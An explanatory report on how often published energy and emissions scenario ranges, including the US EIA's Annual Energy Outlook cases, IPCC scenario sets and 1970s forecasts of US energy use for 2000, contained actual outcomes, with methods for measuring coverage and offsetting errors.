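# Energy and emissions outcomes compared with past scenario ranges, and what the record implies for AI scenarios

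## What a scenario range is and how to test it against what happened

Energy scenarios describe how the supply and use of energy might develop over years or decades. Government agencies, oil companies and climate researchers have published them for more than fifty years, usually in sets that show a range of possible outcomes instead of a single number. Investors and governments use them for planning, and climate scientists use emissions scenarios as inputs to their models. Many of the target years in the older sets have now passed, so researchers can check whether actual outcomes fell between the lowest and highest published values. They have done so for energy use, particular fuels and carbon dioxide emissions. The results also matter to people who write scenarios about advanced artificial intelligence, who must also decide how far apart to set their lowest and highest cases but have far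 fewer past target years to learn from.

### The parts of an outlook

A forecast is what its author expects to happen. A projection is a calculation of what would follow from stated assumptions, whether or not the author believes them. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, publishes a monthly outlook with forecasts for about two years ahead and an annual outlook with projections to mid-century.

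EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) contains eleven runs of a computer model of US energy markets. The central run assumes that the laws and regulations in force in December 2025 stay unchanged through 2050. Energy analysts call such a run the reference case, and so did EIA until this edition. EIA renamed it the "Counterfactual Baseline" because readers kept mistaking the reference case for the agency's preferred or most likely future.

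The other ten runs are side cases that each change one or a few assumptions of the central run. EIA writes that their purpose is to show how the model responds to changes in key inputs. Two of them set economic growth at 2.2% and 1.2% a year, against 1.7% in the central run. Two raise or lower the total oil and gas from each shale well, undiscovered resources, and the pace of technical improvement by 50%. Two vary the cost of zero-carbon power plants. One assumes that the stock of AI servers grows exponentially to 2050, and the last three remove federal rules on power plants, on vehicles, or on both.

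Each of the eleven cases is a scenario, which describes one possible future without giving its probability. The range runs from the lowest to the highest value in the set for one quantity in one year. For example, transportation used about 27 quadrillion British thermal units (quads) of energy in 2025, and EIA's cases put the figure for 2050 at 21 to 25. Actual use could fall outside that range. EIA describes the outlook as "not a set of predictions", and people disagree about whether an outcome outside the range can count against such a set, but the calculation is the same either way.

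### The test, step by step

1. Choose a quantity that both the outlook and later statistics report, such as national electricity sales.
2. Choose a vintage, meaning one edition of the outlook, and a target year. The number of years between them is the horizon.
3. Find the lowest and the highest value that any case gives for that quantity in that year.
4. Look up the realized value. If it lies between the two, score a hit; otherwise score a miss.
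5. Repeat for other quantities, vintages and horizons, and divide the hits by the number of tests.

The resulting share is the coverage. For example, the 2026 vintage counts as a hit at a horizon of 24 years if American transportation uses 23 quads in 2050, and as a miss if it uses 26.

*Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) applied this procedure to eighteen quantities from the Annual Energy Outlook and found an average coverage of 14%. The paper took the highest and lowest values separately for each projected year, so the upper edge of a range may come from one scenario in 2010 and another in 2015. The edges therefore need not match any single scenario that EIA published.

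Errors need to be reported separately for each horizon because they generally grow with distance. In *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, O'Neill and Desai (2003) criticized EIA's own reviews for averaging errors over all horizons, which makes an edition that projects twenty years ahead hard to compare with one that projects eight. The longest horizons also have the least evidence. From the editions since 1982, Kaack and colleagues had 31 projection errors to analyze at the shortest horizons and one at twenty-one years.

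Coverage doesn't measure how far outside the range an outcome fell. A range can also achieve perfect coverage just by being wide enough, as one from zero to infinity would. Statisticians therefore also judge ranges on sharpness, which means that if two ranges contain the outcome equally often, the narrower one is better.

### How often the outcome should fall inside

When forecasters attach a probability to their ranges, an evaluator can compare it with how often the ranges contain the outcome. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, distinguish an interval's nominal level, the probability its author intends, from its coverage probability, how often intervals built that way actually contain the new value. A forecaster is well calibrated when the two agree, so that about 80% of the ranges labelled 80% contain the outcome.

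Most energy scenario sets don't state how often outcomes should fall within their range. Kaack and colleagues note that EIA does not intend its cases to have any particular coverage. For comparison, they give figures of 68% and 95%, which are the coverage of ranges one and two standard deviations either side of a forecast with normally distributed errors, but EIA did not build its side cases that way. Coverage of 50% would be a bad failure for a range labelled 95%, but there is no agreed standard for judging it when the range has no label.

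A rough benchmark is still possible, and it needs only the number of scenarios. Suppose a set gives n different values for some quantity, and add the realized value to make n + 1 numbers. Suppose also that the numbers are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could fall is equally probable; nothing marks the outcome out from the scenario values. Then the outcome has the same chance as each of the others of being the lowest, 1/(n + 1), and the same chance of being the highest. It falls inside the range in all remaining cases:

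1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

For three scenarios that is 2/4, or 50%. It is 60% for four, 90% for nineteen, and 95% for thirty-nine. The formula is a special case of a result in Tian and colleagues, who give (s − r)/(n + 1) as the probability that a new draw lands between the r-th and the s-th lowest of n earlier ones. A three-scenario set that misses half the time therefore does as well as three random draws from the right distribution, so that miss rate alone doesn't show that the set failed.

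Meteorologists test their forecasts in the same way. They run a weather model many times to get an ensemble of forecasts, then record where the observed value ranks among them. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on ensemble weather forecasting, explains that if the observed value is statistically indistinguishable from the ensemble members, it should fall into each gap between neighbouring values equally often. If it falls at or beyond the two ends too often, the ensemble is too narrow.

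Chance alone produces some unevenness. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) points out that even a perfectly reliable ensemble never yields a perfectly flat count. For a three-scenario set with ten independent tests, the benchmark predicts five hits, but a binomial calculation puts the number between two and eight about 98% of the time. Ten tests can therefore identify a set whose range never contains the outcome, but they can't show much more.

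The assumption behind the formula holds reasonably well for weather ensembles but not for energy scenarios, because modelers choose the scenario values on purpose. They often place a high and a low case symmetrically around the central one, as EIA does when it raises and lowers the yield per well by half. All the cases in an outlook also come from one model and share most of its inputs, so an error in a shared assumption shifts the whole range. For example, according to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), the reference case assumes that tax credits for wind and solar projects expire on schedule, but Congress extended them several times, so the projections were too low.

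Side cases also tend to give similar results, since each changes so little. Kaack and colleagues point out that changing several assumptions at once would spread the results further. The number of cases can also make a set look more varied than it is. Eleven exchangeable values would give a benchmark of 83%, and three would give 50%. The economic inputs to all eleven cases of the 2026 outlook come from three scenarios supplied by S&P Global Market Intelligence, a data company. The range for the US population in 2050, 352 to 382 million, is therefore based on something closer to three values than eleven.

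Coverage can also exceed the benchmark without any forecasting skill, because authors exploring extreme futures may place their outer scenarios further apart than random draws would be. The formula is best treated as a correction for the number of scenarios in the set. Coverage far below the benchmark, over enough independent tests, is good evidence that the scenarios were too close together or in the wrong place, but it doesn't show which.

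### Totals, parts and combinations

A total can fall within its scenario range even when every component falls outside its own range. The invented numbers below give energy use in two regions under three scenarios, followed by what happened.

| | Low | Middle | High | Realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 40 | 45 | 50 | 36 |
| Region B | 50 | 55 | 60 | 66 |
| Total | 90 | 100 | 110 | 102 |

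The total fell well inside its range, but both regions fell outside theirs. The middle scenario was 25% too high for region A and about 17% too low for region B. These errors largely offset each other when added, so the middle scenario for the total was only 2% too low. An evaluator would therefore report 100% coverage from testing only the total, but 0% from testing the two regions.

Errors in different sectors have offset each other in real projections. Winebrake and Sakva examined US government forecasts made between 1982 and 1998 in *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts* and found an average error of 0.1% for total energy consumption five years ahead. In the same forecasts, industrial use was 5.9% too high on average and transportation use was 4.5% too low. These are signed averages, so forecasts that were too high in some years also offset forecasts that were too low in others.

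Errors in factors can offset each other, just as errors in the parts of a sum can. Energy consumption equals gross domestic product (GDP) multiplied by energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of GDP. O'Neill and Desai found that EIA's projections of consumption ten to thirteen years ahead had an average error of about 4%. At horizons of ten years or more, however, its projections of GDP were over 15% too high and those of intensity over 15% too low. Multiplying 1.15 by 0.85 gives 0.98, so errors of 15% in each factor would leave the consumption projection only about 2% too low. That projection would still be little help to anyone who needed to know how efficiently the economy would use energy.

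Both studies measured errors in the reference case. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions for IPCC reports* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in ranges. It examined scenarios used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In the set published in 2000, called SRES after the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, actual global carbon dioxide emissions stayed inside the range. Emissions in the mostly rich countries of the OECD fell below the range for those countries, and the scenarios underestimated growth in the rest of the world.

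Requiring several quantities to fall inside their ranges at once makes the test much harder. If each has an 80% chance of doing so and the quantities are independent, the chance that two both fall inside is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The chance drops to 51% for three quantities, 33% for five and 11% for ten. Energy quantities are not independent, since a recession reduces both electricity sales and oil use, and this dependence usually makes the drop smaller. In the extreme case where all ten always fall inside or outside their ranges together, the chance stays at 80%. The joint chance can never be higher than that of the quantity least likely to fall inside its range.

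Full joint coverage also requires the realized values to form a combination that some scenario described. Suppose three invented scenarios have GDP reaching 100, 120 and 140 trillion dollars and emissions reaching 30, 40 and 50 billion tonnes respectively. If GDP turns out to be 135 and emissions 32, each value is inside its own range, but no scenario paired a large economy with low emissions. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) describes how to detect such a mismatch in ensembles by turning each set of values into one number and then ranking the outcome as before. In this example, the number could be emissions per unit of GDP. It is 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36 in the scenarios and 0.24 in the outcome, which is below the scenario range.

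### Choices that change the verdict

Two evaluators can apply the test to the same scenarios and disagree, often because one compares levels and the other compares growth rates. Suppose, again with invented figures, that all the scenarios in a set start at 100 and end between 110 and 120. Statisticians later revise the true starting value to 95, and the quantity ends at 115. The final level is inside the range, but the growth of 21% is above the fastest scenario's 20%. Pedersen and colleagues compared growth rates for the economic and energy variables because starting values differ within and between the scenario databases. Comparing growth rates keeps an old error in baseline data from counting as an error about the future, but a user who needs to know how much energy the world will use may reasonably care about the level.

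The start year also affects the result. Pedersen and colleagues report that world GDP growth fell below the range of the newer Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which begin in 2005, but inside it over the whole period from 1990 to 2020. Short periods are especially likely to mislead. Global emissions grew quickly from 1999 to 2012 and slowly afterwards, so an evaluator in 2007 would have seen quite a different trend from one in 2017.

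A dispute over the SRES scenarios involved several of these choices. Raupach and colleagues argued in 2007 that emissions were growing faster than in most of the fossil-intensive scenarios. Manning, Edmonds and colleagues replied in *Misrepresentation of the IPCC CO2 emission scenarios* (2010) that recent trends were within the range, and that short fluctuations have little bearing on the long-term trends the scenarios describe. Le Quéré, Raupach and Canadell responded in *Recent trends in CO2 emissions* (2010) that the disputed statements were about growth rates. Emissions can grow unusually fast for a few years while their level stays within the range, so much of what each side said could be true at the same time.

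Manning and colleagues also insisted on using the markers, a small number of scenarios that the developers had picked to represent a much larger group. Adding scenarios to a set can widen its range but never narrow it. Any outcome within the markers' range is therefore within the full set's range, and an outcome outside the markers' range may be too. Pedersen and colleagues found that world population growth lay outside the range of the newer set's baseline scenarios but well inside the range once they included the scenarios with climate policy.

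Revised data are less disputed but take a lot of work to handle. Pedersen and colleagues had to multiply the nuclear energy in one scenario database by about three to match current energy statistics, only because the two used different conventions for converting nuclear electricity into primary energy. The "OECD" region covers 24 countries in one scenario set and 44 countries and units in another. Kaack and colleagues had similar problems within a single American series, because EIA had switched from one natural gas price to another and had stopped counting waste coal as coal production. They dropped industrial energy use altogether because they could not correct for a change in its definition. An evaluator who skips such adjustments may count a scenario as wrong when only the accounting differs.

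The number of independent tests is also easy to overstate. An agency that publishes every year will have projected 2020 in ten or more editions, and one unexpected event can put the outcome outside all of their ranges, so ten misses may reflect a single surprise. Kaack and colleagues found that errors at long horizons were highly correlated from one edition to the next, most plainly for coal prices, which EIA overestimated for a long run of years and then underestimated for another. If the results of ten tests have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they measure coverage about as precisely as 1.8 independent tests would, based on the standard formula for the variance of an average.

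## Forecasts of United States energy use for the year 2000

American energy forecasters of the 1960s and 1970s often chose 2000 as their final year, so reviewers could later compare many forecasts with a single outcome. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) simplified a chart from a 1979 US Department of Energy report that summarized dozens of forecasts of primary energy use. Primary energy is the energy content of fuels and other sources before power stations and refineries convert them. They added actual use in 2000 to the chart, and it was at the very bottom of the forecasts.

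Craig and colleagues argue that nobody can validate long-range energy models, and they did not calculate coverage or an average error from the chart. They then examined individual forecasts, grouped by method, and asked why each had gone wrong.

Craig and colleagues' article gives actual use as 105 exajoules (EJ) in the chart's caption but 103 EJ in the text. Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002), a summary of the article, repeats 105. The better choice is 103, which is within about 1% of three official figures. EIA first published a figure of 98.5 quads, or 104 EJ, according to *U.S. Energy Flow*, a series of charts from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* has 98.8 quads, also 104 EJ, in 2017 and 96.7 quads, or 102 EJ, in 2026. The 2026 figure is lower mainly because EIA now counts less primary energy from renewable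 sources. Using 103 also fits the errors stated in the article, which describes a forecast of 172 EJ as more than 65% too high. That description would be wrong if actual use were 105 EJ.

### Energy use and economic growth

For several decades before 1973, American energy use rose in step with GDP. Forecasters could therefore estimate energy use in 2000 from projected GDP, or simply extend the past growth of energy use. Dupree and West, at the Department of the Interior, extended past energy growth in their 1972 forecast, the last official one before the oil embargo. They assumed growth of 3.6% a year, close to the rate of the previous two decades, and forecast 201 EJ for 2000, which was 95% too high. According to EIA data, actual growth from 1970 to 2000 was about 1.3% a year. Over thirty years, the difference between those rates compounds to a 2.9-fold increase instead of a 1.5-fold one.

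Chauncey Starr, a prominent advocate of nuclear power, assumed that economic output would keep growing at its postwar rate and that energy use would keep rising in proportion. Both assumptions made his forecast too high, because economic growth slowed and the economy came to need less energy per dollar of output. Electric utilities overestimated the growth of their own sales in much the same way.

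The relation stopped holding after Arab oil producers cut off sales to the United States in 1973 and a second oil shock followed in 1979. *Low Energy Future for US* (Williams, 1985) reports that real electricity prices for industry doubled between 1972 and 1983, while natural gas prices rose 4.5-fold. Companies that process basic materials had the most reason to economize, because their energy costs in 1980 ranged from 15% to 76% of value added, compared with an average of 3% in other manufacturing. Congress also passed fuel economy standards for cars in 1975. Total energy use rose by only 6% between 1975 and 1985, according to EIA figures. It then grew by 1.7% a year until 2000, about half the rate of the 1950s and 1960s.

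Lovins and Lotspeich (1999), in *Energy Surprises for the 21st Century*, report that energy use per dollar of GDP had fallen by more than 35% since 1973. Not all of that fall came from engineering efficiency, because the ratio also falls when an economy makes less steel and sells more services. One study of five industrial countries attributed about half of the difference between their ratios and the US ratio to the mix of goods and services. Craig and colleagues nevertheless treat efficiency as the main factor the forecasters missed, and the forecasts made after the embargo support this view.

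Forecasts made after the embargo were only somewhat more accurate than earlier ones, so the embargo alone does not explain the errors. Dupree revised his forecast in 1975 to allow for higher prices and new policies, but his new figure of 172 EJ was still 67% too high. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson projected 168 EJ, 63% too high, with a model that estimated the effects of prices and income from past data. They assumed that oil would cost about $25 a barrel and electricity about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, in 2000 dollars, which was close to what Americans actually paid that year. The error must therefore have come from elsewhere in the model, most plausibly from its estimate of how much energy people would use at those prices.

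Craig and colleagues cite a test of this point by Sanstad, Koomey and Laitner, who found that forecasts of this type match actual consumption in 2000 only if they assume energy prices several times higher than the real ones. They blamed how the models handled technology. High prices lead people to design better engines and insulate buildings, and those improvements remain in use after prices fall. A model with a fixed response to price would predict that consumption rises again once prices fall.

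Factors other than price also led to savings. Lovins and Lotspeich point out that Seattle paid roughly half as much for electricity as Chicago, yet saved it twice as fast in the 1990s, and they credit the city's utility for helping its customers. They were campaigners for efficiency, and two cities can't establish much, but the comparison shows how a forecast with correct prices could still be wrong.

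Hudson and Jorgenson's model was far more sophisticated than a trend line, but its error was almost as large as Dupree's. William Ascher, a political scientist who published an appraisal of forecasting in 1978, had warned that there were no decent guidelines for choosing among the available methods. Forecasters could always find a method in hindsight that would have suited a particular case, but this didn't help them choose which to use next. He expected short-term forecasts to improve but not long-term ones, because society changes quickly and in unexpected ways.

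### The 1963 study that was right in 1980

A forecast can also match the outcome for a while without accounting for events such as oil shocks. *Resources in America's Future*, published in 1963 by the research institute Resources for the Future, covered supply and demand for all major American resources from 1960 to 2000. Its projections combined economic assumptions, mostly from government reports, with detailed trends for particular uses, and were adjusted by judgment. They assumed steady growth in energy use and included no oil shocks, but the figure for 1980 was about right.

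The study's medium projection for 2000 was 141 EJ. Actual use in 1960 was 48 EJ, according to EIA data, so a rough reconstruction of the projected path assumes steady growth of about 2.8% a year. That path reaches 62 EJ in 1970, about 13% below actual use of 72 EJ, because actual use grew by 4.2% a year during the 1960s. Actual growth then slowed to 1.4% a year in the 1970s. The path's overestimate of growth in that decade offset its underestimate in the 1960s, and in 1980 the path and actual use were both about 82 EJ.

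The errors stopped cancelling out after 1980. By 1990 the steady path had risen to 107 EJ, against actual use of 89 EJ, and in 2000 the projection of 141 EJ was 37% above the actual 103 EJ. An evaluator who checked the study only in 1980 would have found its twenty-year forecast excellent and might have trusted it for the next twenty years. Hans Landsberg, the study's lead author, looked back on it in 1985 and wrote that a forecaster is "a captive of the time of writing", usually without knowing it.

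Craig and colleagues compare only the medium projection with the outcome, so the 37% measures that projection's error and does not test the study's range.

### Lovins's soft path

Craig and colleagues single out one exception, a scenario by Amory Lovins, a physicist who represented the environmental group Friends of the Earth in Britain. In *Energy Strategy*, Lovins (1976) contrasted two futures for the United States. The "hard path" extended federal policy, with many more coal and nuclear power stations. The "soft path" combined efficient use of energy with small-scale renewable sources, with coal used during the transition. The country then used about 75 quads a year, and most official projections for 2000 were between 130 and 170. Lovins sketched a soft path with about 95 quads (100 EJ) in 2000, which is 2% to 4% below actual use, depending on the edition of EIA's statistics.

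He reached this forecast by asking what people used energy for and how little they could use for the same purposes. He cited a study which found that insulation, better engines and similar measures could nearly double the country's energy efficiency by about the turn of the century. The economy could then keep growing with little more energy than before.

Craig and colleagues describe a survey in which nearly 200 energy specialists graded the major studies of the period from A to E. Specialists who favored growth and nuclear power gave Lovins's work an E for analytical quality, while those who favored conservation and renewables gave it an A−.

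Lovins's fuel mix was much less accurate than his total. The shares that Craig and colleagues print can't be right, because they add up to 75% for the soft path in 2000 and 114% for actual supply. Lovins's original article shows the mix only as bands in a graph, with a note that the proportions are "only indicative and illustrative". *A Critique of Amory Lovins' Soft Energy Path* (Simard 1978) gives the quantities in numbers. It summarizes reports by three consulting groups for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and one group put coal at 29 quads instead of the 25 below, so the split is approximate. The actual figures come from EIA's 2017 edition.

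| | Soft path, quads | Share | Actual, quads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 35 | 37% | 62.1 | 63% |
| Coal | 25 | 26% | 22.6 | 23% |
| Nuclear | 0 | 0% | 7.9 | 8% |
| Renewables | 35 | 37% | 6.1 | 6% |
| Total | 95 | 100% | 98.8 | 100% |

The largest errors in the printed shares are in the soft path, where the shares for oil and gas and for renewables are both printed as 26% but should be 37%, and in actual nuclear energy, which is printed as 22% but should be 8%. The corrected comparison is even less favorable to Lovins on renewables. Nearly half of the 6.1 quads of renewable energy came from hydroelectric dams, and his soft technologies did not include large dams. Without hydroelectricity, renewables supplied 3.3 quads, less than a tenth of the amount in the soft path.

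One of Oak Ridge's consultants, Donovan, Hamester and Rattien, had rightly called the 35 quads "highly improbable" and cited projections of 4% to 6% for renewables in 2000 under favorable conditions. In *A trip down the soft energy path*, a retrospective on the article's first forty years, Lovins concedes that energy supply did not develop as he had sketched. He blames federal policy, which was hostile to renewables for most of the period and outlawed the use of natural gas in power plants from 1978 to 1987. This explanation is fair, since he had made the soft path conditional on "aggressive support", but the miss was large enough that technical optimism may also have contributed.

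Lovins estimated total demand from how efficiently energy would be used and then divided it among sources, so overestimating one fuel meant underestimating another. His errors in the fuels therefore had to offset each other, though for a different reason than in the 1963 study. They don't show that he got the total by luck. Other details give more reason for caution. He expected total use to decline gradually after 2000, whereas actual use had grown by 1.7% a year in the 1990s. He also acknowledges that energy use per dollar took until 2008 to fall by nearly half, which he had expected by about the turn of the century.

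In the retrospective, Lovins says the path was "explicitly not a forecast". RenewEconomy, an energy news site, made the same defense against the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, who had charted failed forecasts of renewable energy. The original graph is titled "An Alternate Illustrative Future", but in 1999 Lovins and Lotspeich wrote that critics had attacked Lovins for "predicting" a major role for efficiency. If the soft path only described what was possible, neither its accurate total nor its inaccurate fuel mix should be judged as a prediction.

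### Whether separate forecasts make a range

Nobody designed the forecasts for 2000 as a scenario set, although they look like one on a single chart. Their range depends on which documents the compiler included. The Department of Energy's chart, for example, left out Lovins's estimate. The table below adds some other estimates from the period, converted to exajoules.

| Estimate for 2000 | EJ | Error against 103 EJ |
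|---|---|---|
| Dupree and West, 1972 | 201 | +95% |
| Most official projections, as of 1976 | 137–179 | +33% to +74% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 | +63% |
| Resources for the Future, medium, 1963 | 141 | +37% |
| Average of a consultant's collection, by 1978 | 125 | +22% |
| Institute for Energy Analysis, 1976 | 107–133 | +3% to +29% |
| Soft path, 1976 | 100 | −3% |
| Lowest case before a National Research Council panel, 1976 | 74 | −28% |

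The outcome lies just below the collection's range unless the last two rows are included. Coverage computed from such a collection therefore depends partly on which forecasts the compiler included. The typical error also varies between collections. The Energy Research Group, another of the consultants whose work Simard summarized, gathered estimates from a variety of sources, and their average was only 22% too high. The errors of 60% or more that Craig and colleagues discuss in detail were not typical of all the forecasts in circulation by the late 1970s.

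The collection also combines forecasts made in different years. Its highest figure dates from before the embargo, and a planner in 1979 would have had good reason to discard it. Removing outdated forecasts would have lowered the top of the range but left the bottom, the end that mattered, unchanged.

The outcome's position relative to the forecasts is still informative. If the outcome were equally likely to take any rank among thirty forecasts, it would fall below all of them with a probability of 1/31, or about 3%. More likely, the forecasters shared a mistaken assumption, most obviously that energy use would keep its old relation to economic growth, so their misses provide little more evidence than a single miss would.

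Craig and colleagues go further and conclude that forecasters "systematically underestimated uncertainties". Their chart is weak evidence for that, because the spread between single-figure forecasts measures how much forecasters disagreed, not how unsure each was. A range published by a single group is a fairer test. In 1976 the Institute for Energy Analysis, at Oak Ridge, gave a likely range of 101 to 126 quads for 2000 and thought the lower end more probable. Actual use was 98.8 quads according to the 2017 statistics, about 2% below the bottom of the range.

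## How often the Annual Energy Outlook's range of cases contained the outcome

The Institute for Energy Analysis published a single range for 2000, and one narrow miss is weak evidence. The Annual Energy Outlook allows a larger test because EIA has published it almost every year since 1982, with more than one case in each edition.

### How EIA builds the cases

EIA has used the National Energy Modeling System (NEMS) since the 1994 edition. NEMS is a computer model with linked modules for fuel supply, power stations and refineries, and each group of energy users. Building a reference case takes roughly five steps.

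1. Analysts enter the laws and regulations in force at a cutoff date. A policy with an end date expires on that date.
2. They take a path for economic growth from an outside firm and set a path for world oil prices.
3. The modules calculate how much energy people would use and producers would supply, and the model adjusts prices until the two agree.
4. EIA feeds the energy results back into the economic model and repeats the calculation until the numbers settle.
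5. For up to two years ahead, EIA keeps the results consistent with its short-term forecasts.

EIA produces a side case by repeating the run with different inputs, and its choice of inputs has varied a lot. *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation*, by the EIA analysts Holte and Reiser, reviewed the editions up to 1998 and found that some had no economic growth cases. Of the others, some aimed for a broad band around the reference growth rate and some for a narrow one. In the 1986 and 1987 editions, the high-growth case also assumed low oil prices, which raised projected energy use more than faster growth alone would have.

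The number of cases has varied too. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* (2018) says that full editions with many side cases alternate with shorter editions that have only a few. Kaack and colleagues found that the gap between the highest and lowest cases changes greatly between editions and tends to be larger when there are more cases. The range can therefore narrow from one year to the next without anyone at EIA becoming more certain.

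Most side cases keep the assumption that laws will not change. Holte and Reiser defend this assumption as a baseline for analyzing new policies, but they also write that it "virtually guarantees that the forecasts will be in error".

### The 14% result

Kaack and colleagues found average coverage of 14% (13.7% before rounding) across the 2003 to 2014 editions. They left out the 2009 edition, when EIA updated its reference case, but not its side cases, after publication.

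The sample sizes in the paper's appendix imply 62 comparisons for each of the eighteen quantities, or 1,116 in all. These amount to much less than 1,116 independent pieces of evidence, because they use eleven editions and outcomes from only twelve years, 2004 to 2015, and the prices of oil, gas and coal each appear twice, in nominal and constant dollars.

Even so, the result is poor, since the range of three random draws from the right distribution would contain the outcome half the time. If the 1,116 comparisons are equivalent to only ten independent tests, a set of cases with a true coverage of 50% would contain the outcome in two or fewer of them about 5% of the time, so bad luck is a possible but unlikely explanation.

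Coverage varied by quantity and by horizon. The appendix shows both breakdowns only as charts, with axes marked no higher than 30%, so coverage can't have been close to half for any quantity. It was therefore low for every quantity, not just for a few that pulled down the average.

The ranges missed outcomes partly because of where they were centered. For ten of the eighteen quantities, the reference case was less accurate than assuming no change from the latest value. Kaack and colleagues attribute this to changes of trend in that decade, such as the end of growth in electricity sales, and don't expect that result to hold generally. For natural gas prices and electricity sales, adding the highest and lowest cases to the reference case barely improved its score on a standard measure of probabilistic forecasts. For all eighteen quantities, intervals built from EIA's past errors scored significantly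 better than the cases.

### Whether short horizons lower the figure

All the cases in an edition start from nearly the same values, so the width of their range is close to zero in the first years. Including those years could make coverage look worse than it is for the years that planners care about.

The 14% is an average over horizons 2 to 9, so it already leaves out the worst horizons, 0 and 1. Kaack and colleagues number the year before an edition's release as horizon 0 and the release year as horizon 1. Coverage at horizon 2 may still be lowered, because EIA ties the first two years to its short-term forecasts. If coverage was zero at horizon 2, and each horizon counts equally, the other seven horizons averaged 15.7%. If it was zero at horizons 2, 3 and 4, the remaining five still averaged 22%.

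A range that is narrow at short horizons does not necessarily miss more often, because the errors are also small at first. The standard deviation of the error in electricity sales was 2.3% at horizon 2 and 7.6% at horizon 9. Coverage depends on whether the range widens as fast as the errors grow. The low average coverage shows that the range was too narrow for the errors, or too far off center, over most of the period.

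### An unusually bad decade

The years in this test were harder to project than earlier years, as the extreme errors in EIA's reference case show. An error is extreme if it lies in the highest or lowest 2.5% of all reference-case errors since 1985 for the same quantity and the same range of years ahead (one to five, six to ten, or eleven to twenty-one). For natural gas production one to five years ahead, an extreme error is a projection more than 12% too high or more than 20% too low.

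Extreme errors were more frequent in 2005–2014 than in the previous decade for 15 of 17 quantities, including GDP and inflation. For ten of them, every extreme overestimate since 1985 fell in 2005–2014. Those ten were GDP, oil production, electricity sales, the production and consumption of both gas and coal, and total, residential and transportation energy use. Coal projections for 2012 were especially poor, and 47% of them were extreme overestimates.

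A simulation can check whether chance would produce such a cluster. Each simulated projection has a 2.5% chance of being an extreme overestimate and a 2.5% chance of being an extreme underestimate, whatever its year. The simulated errors are correlated between quantities, as they were in real editions. Of 1,000 simulated records, fewer than 5% had an increase in 15 or more quantities, and fewer than 0.5% had 10 or more quantities with all their extreme overestimates in the last decade.

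The simulation does not account for one surprise producing errors in many successive editions. Allowing for this could push the first probability above 5%. The second would stay below 5% unless the correlation between successive errors were about 99%, and the median correlation was 75%. The grouping of horizons may also exaggerate the increase somewhat, because only recent years can have a projection made twenty-one years earlier, as EIA's projections began in 1982. But other groupings gave broadly similar results, so the cluster of overestimates is probably real. It began before the recession of 2007–2009 and the main growth of shale drilling, both of which then added to it.

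The evidence for the 1990s gives little reason to think that coverage was better in a calmer decade. Holte and Reiser report that the later editions in their review underestimated GDP even in the high-growth case. Extreme errors had also occurred in earlier projections. In *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*, Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994) examined forecasts for over 170 energy-producing and energy-consuming sectors and found that the normal distribution did not capture how often very large errors occurred.

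### Errors that offset each other, until they didn't

EIA's early projections of total energy use were accurate on average. Holte and Reiser put the mean absolute error at 1.7% for the editions up to 1998. *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts* attributed part of this accuracy to offsetting errors in the projections, which were too high for industrial energy use and too low for transportation. It found no improvement within any sector over two decades. Sakva's thesis (2005) reports that EIA consistently overestimated or consistently underestimated almost every quantity, with price errors of up to 250%.

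O'Neill and Desai found the other pair of offsetting errors at horizons of ten years or more, where projected GDP was too high and projected energy intensity too low. At horizons under seven years, GDP was too low and energy intensity too high, mainly because the estimates of starting-year GDP were too low. They suspected that the long-run GDP error came from the growth forecasts, which an outside firm supplied. Holte and Reiser blame the recession of 1990–91, which was not in the early editions' forecasts.

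The error in energy intensity is harder to explain. O'Neill and Desai list several candidates:

- people bought more energy as their incomes rose than the model assumed;
- the model had the wrong response to prices;
- projected prices were too high;
- projected efficiency was too optimistic.

They did not test which was right, but they pointed out that correcting only GDP or only energy intensity would make the projection of total energy use worse.

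The errors later changed direction. In EIA's 2018 review, which covers the editions from 1994 onward, projections of total energy use were too high in 82% of comparisons and projections of energy intensity in 84%. Projections of industrial use were too high in 83% and of transportation use in 80%. Transportation projections had previously been too low, so the sector errors now mostly added up instead of offsetting each other. The mean absolute error for total energy was 8.2%, almost five times the figure in the 1998 evaluation. Some of that increase comes from longer horizons, since the later review includes projections up to about twenty years ahead.

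Users who adjusted EIA's totals upward based on the early record would have made them less accurate. Kaack and colleagues tested this kind of correction by shifting the reference case by its median past error. Over their test period, the shift improved projections for only two of the eighteen quantities, coal production and residential energy use.

### EIA's own comparison with the side cases

EIA's earlier reviews concentrated on the reference case, but its March 2026 retrospective comes with data for most cases published since 2005 and charts a few of them against the outcomes. The table summarizes its findings.

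| Quantity | Outcome compared with the reference case | Outcome compared with the side cases |
|---|---|---|
| Oil production and petroleum net imports | Production higher, imports lower | Generally inside the high and low supply cases |
| Natural gas production | Higher | Above nearly all cases, in some years even the high supply case |
| Coal consumption | Lower | Below most cases |
| Total energy, electricity sales, transportation energy | Lower | No comparison |
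| Wind and solar generation | Higher | No comparison |
| Nuclear generation | Close | No comparison |
| Electricity prices | Close or slightly lower | Cases differ little before 2030 |
| Natural gas and coal prices | Generally lower | Cases differ little before 2030 |

EIA doesn't report what percentage of outcomes fell within its range of cases, and "generally inside" is a judgment based on a chart. Oil is the clearest example of outcomes falling within the range, but EIA adds that even its high supply projections underestimated how fast production would grow. For most other quantities, readers would have to calculate the percentage from the data file.

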